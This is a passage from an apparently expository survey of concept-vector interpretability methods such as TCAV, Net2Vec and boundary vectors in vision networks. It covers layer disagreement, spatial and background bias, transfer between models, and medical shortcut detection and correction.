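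Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold for all possible activations only if f is a linear function plus a part that repeats exactly after each step u. A purely linear f qualifies, since multiplying u by its matrix gives v. An ordinary network with ReLUs is very unlikely to have this form. But real images don't produce all possible activations, so two vectors could still be consistent on a particular dataset if each unit is above zero for all the images or below zero for all of them, and adding u doesn't change this.

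The researchers measured the mismatch in ResNet-50 for the concept *striped*, using steps of 1 per cent of the activations' typical length. CAVs from two layers matched better than random vectors, but the mismatch remained above zero even when they optimised the later layer's vector to reduce it.

For TCAV scores to agree, the layers only need to lie on the same side of neutral. For each concept and class, let p be the share of layers whose score is higher than the average for random vectors. The agreement score is

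|2p − 1|,

which is 1 if all layers point the same way and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements. In ResNet-50, it averaged 0.868 over eight layers and 96 combinations of concept and class. If each of the eight layers had given its answer at random, the average would have been about 0.27.

The layers still disagreed often enough to matter. They split evenly in 5.5 per cent of cases on Elements and 2.1 per cent on ImageNet. An appendix also reports scores below 0.2 for 7 of the 96 ImageNet combinations (7.3 per cent). Scores were 0.5 or less in 23 per cent of cases on Elements and 14 per cent on ImageNet. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that six disagree with the other two.

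These conflicts can occur even if every layer encodes the concept well. On Elements, classifiers for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in each layer the researchers used. But the concept *cross* had a positive influence on the class *solid red square* in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In ResNet-50, *striped* seemed to have a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer but not in earlier ones, although the classifiers for *striped* were more than 96 per cent accurate throughout. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors from different layers represent different aspects of a concept. Images generated from the *car* vectors support this, showing box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

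One recommendation is to compute concept vectors in several layers. If the results conflict, a score from a single layer isn't trustworthy, and the conflict doesn't show which layer is right. Choosing a late layer isn't always safe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers of ResNet50 in which the vector for *dog* did not clearly favour dog breeds over the other classes.

Agreement between layers is also weak evidence that the label is right. If all the red objects in a probe set are triangles, the vector for *red* may reflect shape as well as color in every layer. *GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from different layers into one by training a shared space in which vectors for the same concept lie close together and vectors from random images lie further away. This gives a more stable result, but it can't remove an error that all the layers share.

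### Stripes on the left

The CAV for a convolutional layer usually has a separate weight for each filter at each position, so it can encode where a concept appears as well as what it looks like. To make this visible, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights back into the layer's grid and calculate the length of the list of weights at each position. For row i, column j and D filters, this spatial norm is

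S(i, j) = √(v(i, j, 1)² + v(i, j, 2)² + … + v(i, j, D)²).

In a layer with two filters and two positions, a CAV might have weights (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. Its spatial norms are 5 and 0. Activations on the right don't affect the dot product with this vector, and gradients there don't affect the TCAV score.

The researchers made probe sets in which striped objects appeared only on the left or only on the right. The label *striped* would fit both sets, but the vectors differed. Each vector had higher dot products with images whose stripes were on the same side as in its probe set. The vectors' spatial norms were also larger where the stripes had appeared, and near zero in some of the other regions.

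They also used such vectors to test whether a network treats positions alike. For this, they added classes such as *striped triangle on the left*. The TCAV scores for that class were high for *stripes left* and *triangle left*, but those for *stripes right* and *triangle right* were often no different from the scores of random vectors. The logic is clearest if we write the sensitivity as a sum over positions,

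S(h) = g₁ · v₁ + g₂ · v₂ + …,

where g₁ and v₁ are the gradient and the CAV's weights at the first position. If the gradient were the same everywhere, moving the CAV's weights from left to right would not change the sum. Different scores therefore suggest that the gradient depends on position.

The conclusion is right in this case, because a network can't recognise *striped triangle on the left* without distinguishing left from right. But the test can also indicate that a network distinguishes them when it doesn't. Suppose a logit is the larger of two activations, one from the left and one from the right. Swapping the two sides never changes the logit, so the network doesn't distinguish them. If all the images of a class have the object on the left, though, only the left activation affects the logit, so a vector for the left has a TCAV score of 1 and a vector for the right has a score of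 0. Moving the object in the picture and comparing the logits would avoid this problem.

The output of a convolutional network can depend on position even when nobody intends it to. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis based partly on the same experiments, explains that this dependence comes from pooling over small patches and from padding (the extra values added around the edges of a picture). It arises even though a convolution uses the same weights everywhere and pooling over the whole grid at the end discards position.

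Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking a map of the spatial norms, but a map averaged across vectors can hide problems in individual ones. When they fitted *striped* vectors in ResNet-50 with different random negative images, each map was uneven in its own way, but the average looked uniform. Even a single vector's uniform map can hide a dependence on position. With weights of (3, 4) on the left and (−3, −4) on the right, both norms are 5, but the vector scores the same pattern high on one side and low on the other. Averaging the weights at each position would reveal this difference, giving 3.5 and −3.5, but would miss a position with weights of 4 and −4, which average to zero despite their large effect.

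Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their vector for *building* accidentally depended on position. It often responded to the upper corners of the picture, which they suspect help distinguish outdoor scenes from indoor ones. Using a single weight per filter, as Net2Vec does, made this much less common. A vector with one weight per filter can't represent position, so it suits the concept *stripes* but not "stripes on the left".

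### The usual background

A concept vector can encode an object's surroundings as well as the object, even when it has only one weight per filter. The activations at one position depend on a patch of the image, which can include the object and its surroundings. Net2Vec also learns a concept by contrasting it with the background of the training images, so its vector depends on what those backgrounds contain.

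Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested this on more than 50 concepts from two image collections, using seven networks. They cut out each object and replaced its background with a photo of a place, a mosaic of such photos, or a computer-generated scene. They then used concept vectors trained on the original pictures to predict the object's mask. They scored the predictions by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by either one. If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

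For objects pasted onto photos, these are the percentage changes in that measure for Net2Vec, compared with an arbitrary background:

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Horse | +8.0 | −12.5 | −15.1 | −0.1 |
| Car | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.8 |
| Train | +14.8 | −22.8 | −32.5 | −4.9 |

Much of the variation comes from the difficulty of the background. Most objects are easier to outline in an open field than among machines, regardless of what the vector encodes about their usual surroundings. The result for cats is better evidence of bias, because their scores rise indoors, where scores for most other concepts fall. This suggests that the *cat* vector encodes indoor scenery as a sign of a cat.

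An object's usual background doesn't always help. Cars did worse on roads, and so did street signs, by 9.7 per cent. Schwalbe and colleagues are particularly concerned about animals on roads, which a driving system must not miss. For *red fox*, the measure rose by 3.5 per cent in fields and fell by 0.9 per cent on roads, so the effect is in the direction they worry about, but it is small.

Their remedy is to train the concept vectors on randomised backgrounds as well. This produced clearly different vectors, which did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original pictures. One new background per training image was enough. Training this way also improved the results for *cow* and *dining table* across backgrounds, which exposed problems that testing had not revealed. A comparison between backgrounds would not reveal a vector that does equally badly on all of them. If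 a weakness remains after randomised training, it may come from how the network itself encodes the concept.

The check covers only the backgrounds someone supplies, and it needs an outline of every object. It can also count correct answers as mistakes. If the new background is a kitchen that already contains a chair, a vector for *chair* is penalised for marking it, because the true mask includes only the pasted chair. Schwalbe and colleagues tried to filter out such backgrounds, but imperfectly. They also leave open whether a biased vector predicts failures of the network itself. A vector for *fox* could work poorly on roads even if the network recognises the fox there, using information the vector does not capture.

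## Do the methods and findings carry over to other networks and data?

The procedure for computing a *loop* vector in a small MNIST network is easier to reuse on other networks and data than the result or the vector itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted their concept regions to heartbeat recordings and bird images as well as digits, and a linear classifier can take any list of activations as input. The result has to be checked again in each new network, and the vector can't be used elsewhere without further work.

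### Why a vector doesn't fit another network

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer with two units outputs (3, 1) for a picture, and the weights for a class are (2, −1). The logit is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If we swap the units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the layer outputs (1, 3), the class weights become (−1, 2), and the logit is still 5. The two networks give the same answer for every picture. But adding (1, 0) to the layer's output raises the logit by 2 in the original network and lowers it by 1 in the reordered one, where the matching vector is (0, 1).

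The units in a 64-unit layer can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and the random starting weights determine which order a network ends up with. Separately trained networks also differ in ways that reordering can't undo, because they don't compute exactly the same function.

The vector could still be converted if a linear map connected the two latent spaces. Suppose the activations in network B are M times those in network A, where M is an invertible matrix. If adding the concept shifts the activations by u in network A, it shifts them by Mu in network B. A classifier's weights w instead become (M⁻¹)ᵀw, because their dot product with the activations has to stay the same. Rescaling a unit, as in the discussion of pattern CAVs, is a simple case. Multiplying its activations by 10 makes the shift in that unit ten times as large but the classifier's weight a tenth as large. The two rules agree only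 if M preserves distances, as a rotation does. Anyone moving a vector between networks therefore needs to know whether it is meant to detect the concept or to add it.

One could estimate M by running the same pictures through both networks and fitting the matrix that best predicts one network's activations from the other's. The remaining error would measure how far the networks are from a linear match.

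### Moving the concept instead of the vector

A more general approach moves the rule that reads the concept. Let l₁ and l₂ be the functions that turn a picture into a latent point in models 1 and 2, and let c₁ read the concept from a point in model 1. The matching rule for model 2 is

c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))).

The method takes a point z in model 2, finds the picture that produces it, runs that picture through model 1 and reads off the concept there.

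The new rule can be much more complicated than the old one. For example, a row of ten cells might contain a red circle and a moving blue circle. Model 1 stores the two positions and the blue circle's direction of travel, so c₁ only has to read the third number. Model 2 stores a code from 0 to 5 for each cell. The code for the blue circle's cell includes the circle's direction, so c₂ has to search all ten cells to find it.

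The inverse l₂⁻¹ exists only if no two pictures produce the same point in model 2. An image classifier is unlikely to meet this condition, since it isn't trained to keep details that don't help it choose a class. But the condition is stricter than necessary, because the rule still works if all the pictures that share a point agree on the concept. In a completely collapsed layer, where all 8s share one point, the rule could move the digit but not the stroke thickness.

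In practice, we can run a set of pictures through both models, label each picture with c₁, and train a classifier to predict these labels from model 2's activations, without computing the inverse. This is the usual way to find a concept vector, except that model 1 labels the images instead of a person. Any mistake in c₁ passes into the labels, so if the *red* detector in model 1 also responds to triangles, the new one will learn to do the same.

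### A shoe two pixels taller

A short research project in 2022 looked for matching concepts in two models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The models were variational autoencoders, not classifiers. In each model, an encoder turns a picture into a latent point, and a decoder tries to redraw the picture from that point. Both models had 20 latent dimensions available, but the smaller one usually used about 5 and the larger one about 10.

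The researchers took a picture of a shoe and rounded its pixel values so that texture would not interfere. They made a copy with two white pixels added on top, and used the difference between the two pictures' latent points as a vector for *shoe height*. In the smaller model, moving along this vector made the decoder draw taller shoes. It also worked roughly for another shoe from the dataset, if the steps were not too large. In the larger model, a vector computed the same way made the shoes brighter as well as taller.

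The researchers tried to separate the two properties by computing a brightness vector and looking for a direction at right angles to it. This failed because the brightness vector depended on how they had brightened the shoe, and moving along it also made the shoe taller.

Subtraction works only if the brightness vector contains no height. Suppose pure height is (1, 0) and pure brightness is (0, 1), but the measured vectors are (1, 1) for height and (0.5, 1) for brightness. Removing the part of (1, 1) along (0.5, 1) leaves (0.4, −0.2). Moving along this vector makes the shoe taller but also darker, because the subtraction removed too much brightness.

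The mixed vector may not have been a mistake, because adding two white pixels also makes a picture slightly brighter. A cleaner test would use several shoes, edited to be taller with the same total brightness. The project also provides little evidence about moving concepts between models. The researchers edited the shoe and computed a new vector for each autoencoder, so they reused the procedure but never applied the rule for c₂.

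### Boundary vectors in a vision transformer

Walker used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 to follow concept vectors through the layers of a larger network. The concepts were CIFAR-10's categories, such as *automobile* and *horse*.

Both CAVs and concept boundary vectors became easier to fit in later layers. This is consistent with results from Crabbé and van der Schaar's small MNIST network, where the accuracy of concept regions tended to rise with depth. By layer 6, a classifier could already separate the categories fairly well.

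However, the search for nearest pairs found fewer pairs in later layers, so the boundary vectors there depended on less data. Walker acknowledges the risk of overfitting but considers the falling number of pairs a useful sign of the boundary's shape. Another concern is that nearest pairs can stand in for matched pairs only if the two concepts lie close together, which becomes less likely as a network separates its categories.

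Walker also measured layer consistency, meaning whether a step along the vector in one layer produces the matching step in a later layer. Boundary vectors were usually more consistent than CAVs, and the mismatch was largest around layers 5 and 6. But this test favours vectors built from differences. If the calculation between two layers were linear, differences of means would match exactly for any concept, while a classifier's weights generally would not. The steps were also very long. In the printed formula, each is as long as an average activation vector, while Nicolson and colleagues used steps 1 per cent of that length.

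A further check used features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The features most similar to a concept vector responded to images of that vector's target category. Similarity was higher for boundary vectors than for CAVs, but low for both. The main evidence for boundary vectors comes from logit influence, concept algebra and the pushes from one class to another, which Walker reports only for MNIST and not for the transformer.

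### One vector for every image

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate Net2Vec vector to the outlined object in each image, and so found the groups of near, middle-distance and distant cars. They used four classifiers and two object detectors, which also locate objects in a picture. Three of the six networks were transformers. The images showed people, vehicles and animals, including capybaras, an animal the networks had not seen in training.

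Combinations of filters usually beat single filters in these newer networks too, as Fong and Vedaldi had found. Single filters produced the worst outlines of all the methods compared. Many concepts formed several clusters, and different concepts overlapped, with more than 20 per cent of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonging to another concept. Cars, buses and trucks were often mixed, partly because *truck* covers everything from vans to semi-trailers and partly because some vehicles were labelled as both car and truck.

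The rise in separation towards the output held only for the classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors for all concepts together and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster:

| Network | Type | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | Classifier | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ViT | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
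| YOLOv5 | Detector | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DETR | Detector | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

They attribute the different pattern in detectors to the more complicated connections between a detector's layers. A detector also has to locate objects, which may matter more in its last layers than separating categories.

A concept can produce several clusters even if one vector would be enough to find it. Each vector is fitted to one image and describes what distinguishes the object from that image's background, so a cat on a sofa and a cat on grass can have different vectors. The vectors for *person* grouped by activities such as tennis and surfing. Outlines made with the average vector of the best-matching cluster were about as accurate as those made with Net2Vec's single vector, or slightly more accurate. The gap should have been larger if a single vector lost much information.

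Many different weight vectors also fit the same outline in a single image. For instance, with 14 by 14 positions and 300 filters, a flat boundary can split the 196 points in almost any way. The starting weights and image resolution strongly affected whether the fit succeeded. With the recommended settings, 96.7 per cent of fits failed completely in the earliest tested layer of SWIN, a transformer that processes the picture in small windows.

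### Cats, dogs and cars

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied the arrangement of concepts without fitting any concept vectors. They took 100 photographs per category and recorded the activations just before the output layer of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two photograph classifiers. For each category, they averaged the activations and scaled the result to add up to 1. They call this list a blueprint, Q. Scaling a single image's activations in the same way gives P, and the mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

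P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log(P₂/Q₂) + …

It is zero if the image activates the units in the same proportions as the blueprint. For P = (0.75, 0.25) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.13. Doubling all the image's activations does not change the value, because the scaling removes their overall strength.

In both networks, images matched the blueprint of their own category best. Cats and dogs had the most similar blueprints, and cats and cars the least similar. Walker's result for digits, where the vectors from 7 and 9 to 0 resembled each other, also suggested that similar-looking classes lie close together. But training may have contributed little to the order of similarity among the blueprints. Photographs of cats and dogs already look more alike than photographs of cats and cars, and Ponde and colleagues don't report a comparison with raw pixels or an untrained network.

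Activations were less consistent for categories missing from the training labels, such as microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral patterns. The blueprint for Indian roads also fitted Turkish roads worse than it fitted other Indian roads. The Indian and Turkish photographs came from separate collections, so the cameras may have differed too.

The blueprint for sleeping cats, by contrast, fitted standing cats equally well. So pose hardly changes the mismatch, but the activations might still encode pose, just as the activations in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks still encoded the original classes. None of these measurements tests whether the network uses a concept.

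### Medical concepts in a melanoma classifier

The clearest failure to carry over comes from medicine. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for features dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. They also hand-labelled three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the picture.

On their synthetic shapes, concept classifiers were highly accurate. Here the accuracy depended strongly on the concept and on the negative images:

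| Concepts | Negative images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random | 50–65% |
| Medical | Feature labelled *absent* | 60–75% |
| Possible shortcuts | Random | 80–90% |

Random negatives are a harder test than they appear, because some of them contain the concept. If half of them do, a perfect detector would be marked wrong on those images and score only 75 per cent on a balanced test. The improvement with *absent* images may therefore come partly from cleaner test labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the opposite for chest X-rays, where *absent* images lowered accuracy.

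The *absent* images caused another problem. The vectors for *regular vascular structures* and *irregular vascular structures* had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while the *regular* vector had a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues expected opposites to point in different directions and suspect that the shared negative images made these two more similar. Both vectors should partly represent the presence of vessels, though, because both were trained against skin that has none. A relative CAV from *regular* to *irregular* would remove what they share, but the experiment doesn't include one.

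These problems were hard to detect from the TCAV scores, which were similar for both kinds of negative images and often agreed across layers. The scores also looked medically sensible, with high values for irregular features in malignant cases. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores.

The vectors for possible shortcuts were better, but not always clearer. The one for dark borders relied mainly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images raised its accuracy but didn't make it rely much more evenly on the whole image. Rulers appeared to have a positive influence on melanoma predictions at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than 1 percentage point. Dark borders and corners also became harder to detect in later layers, so accuracy doesn't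 rise with depth for every concept.

### Removing a shortcut

A concept vector can also be a tool for correcting a network. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* by Delzer and Bender (2026), five correction methods compete on networks that rely on a shortcut. Two of the methods use concept vectors. One of these is a projection, which replaces the activations h by

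h − (v · (h − z))v,

where v is the shortcut's vector, scaled to length 1, and z is the average for images without the shortcut. This gives every image the same value along v, so later layers can no longer use that direction. The other method trains the network further with the kind of penalty that Pahde and colleagues used against timestamps.

The simplest test used Squares, a set of small synthetic pictures. The class depended on the brightness of a small square, but in 98 per cent of the images the background brightness also indicated the class. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on 800 of these pictures. It classified 97.5 per cent of validation images correctly, because those images had the same shortcut. On a test set where all four combinations of class and background were equally common, its accuracy was 51.1 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

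They computed v from images of one class only. If they had used both classes, the vector for a dark background would also have included the brightness of the square, much as *red* became mixed with *triangle* in the Elements images.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The last column is a method without concept vectors, which uses a second network to edit the training pictures and a trusted judge to label the results:

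| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Projection | Penalty | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer, hospital | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Concept vectors helped on both real and synthetic images, but they barely helped when the shortcut was gender, which has no single simple visual sign. In another version of the cancer data, with a different imbalance, projection raised accuracy from 75.4 to 81.5 per cent, while the penalty and the edited pictures did not improve it. Editing has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because it used a network trained on balanced data as its judge. In practice, a human expert would fill that role.

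Small differences between methods may be noise. The researchers chose the settings using validation sets that usually contained only two images of each rare combination. When they replaced the true shortcut labels for Squares with nearly identical automatic ones, the penalty method's accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent. They also treated the choice between an SVM's vector and a pattern CAV as a setting to tune, so the table doesn't show whether the advantage of pattern CAVs carries over.

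A method for finding unnamed shortcuts can look reliable on synthetic shapes and fail on photographs. Delzer and Bender generated labels automatically by clustering heatmaps of the network's decisions, and these labels were consistently accurate only for Squares, the synthetic dataset. For smiling faces, the labels in one rare group were only 20 per cent accurate. For blond hair, the clusters often followed the colour of the background, and the method produced no usable labels.

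### Ranking thousands of concepts in multimodal models

Large multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes concept vectors for these models without labelling any images by hand. A separate model scores how well each image matches each of about 20,000 words. For each word, ridge regression finds the vector that best predicts these scores from the multimodal model's activations. A concept's importance is Walker's logit influence, with the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", replacing the logit.

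To check the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on simple shapes inspired by the Elements dataset. They then edited the shapes to measure the true effect of each property. Across eight pairs of properties, such as square/circle, the correlation between the importance scores and the true effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but the method failed for left/right and top/bottom.

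Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs in convolutional networks could represent position. The failure here might come from the automatic labels or from the multimodal model's activations. Labelling the left and right images by hand would show which.

The ranking was more reliable when the test images had different correlations from the training images. Janizek and colleagues trained models on shapes where a property was negatively correlated with the label, then used probe images where the correlation was positive. Their method identified the direction of the property's effect in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for a method that only correlates properties with answers. This looks better than TCAV's performance on Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars, but the task was easier because the models used the property, whereas the difficulty with the bars was a colour that the network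 ignored.

Misleading labels were as much of a problem as in small networks. For hollow and filled ellipses, the expected names gave no significant result, so the researchers used *loops* and *spots* instead. In photographs of skin, the concepts *tattoo* and *purpura* (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) responded to the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark biopsy sites. *Hair* responded mainly to scalps.

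The researchers therefore treated each concept as a hypothesis and tested it by changing pictures. For OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the ranking suggested that ink would always raise the probability of "malignant" on darker skin, but would raise it on lighter skin only if the prompt contained no worked examples. They drew blue and purple dots on generated pictures of skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. The method needs access to gradients, so it cannot run directly on commercial models that return only answers.
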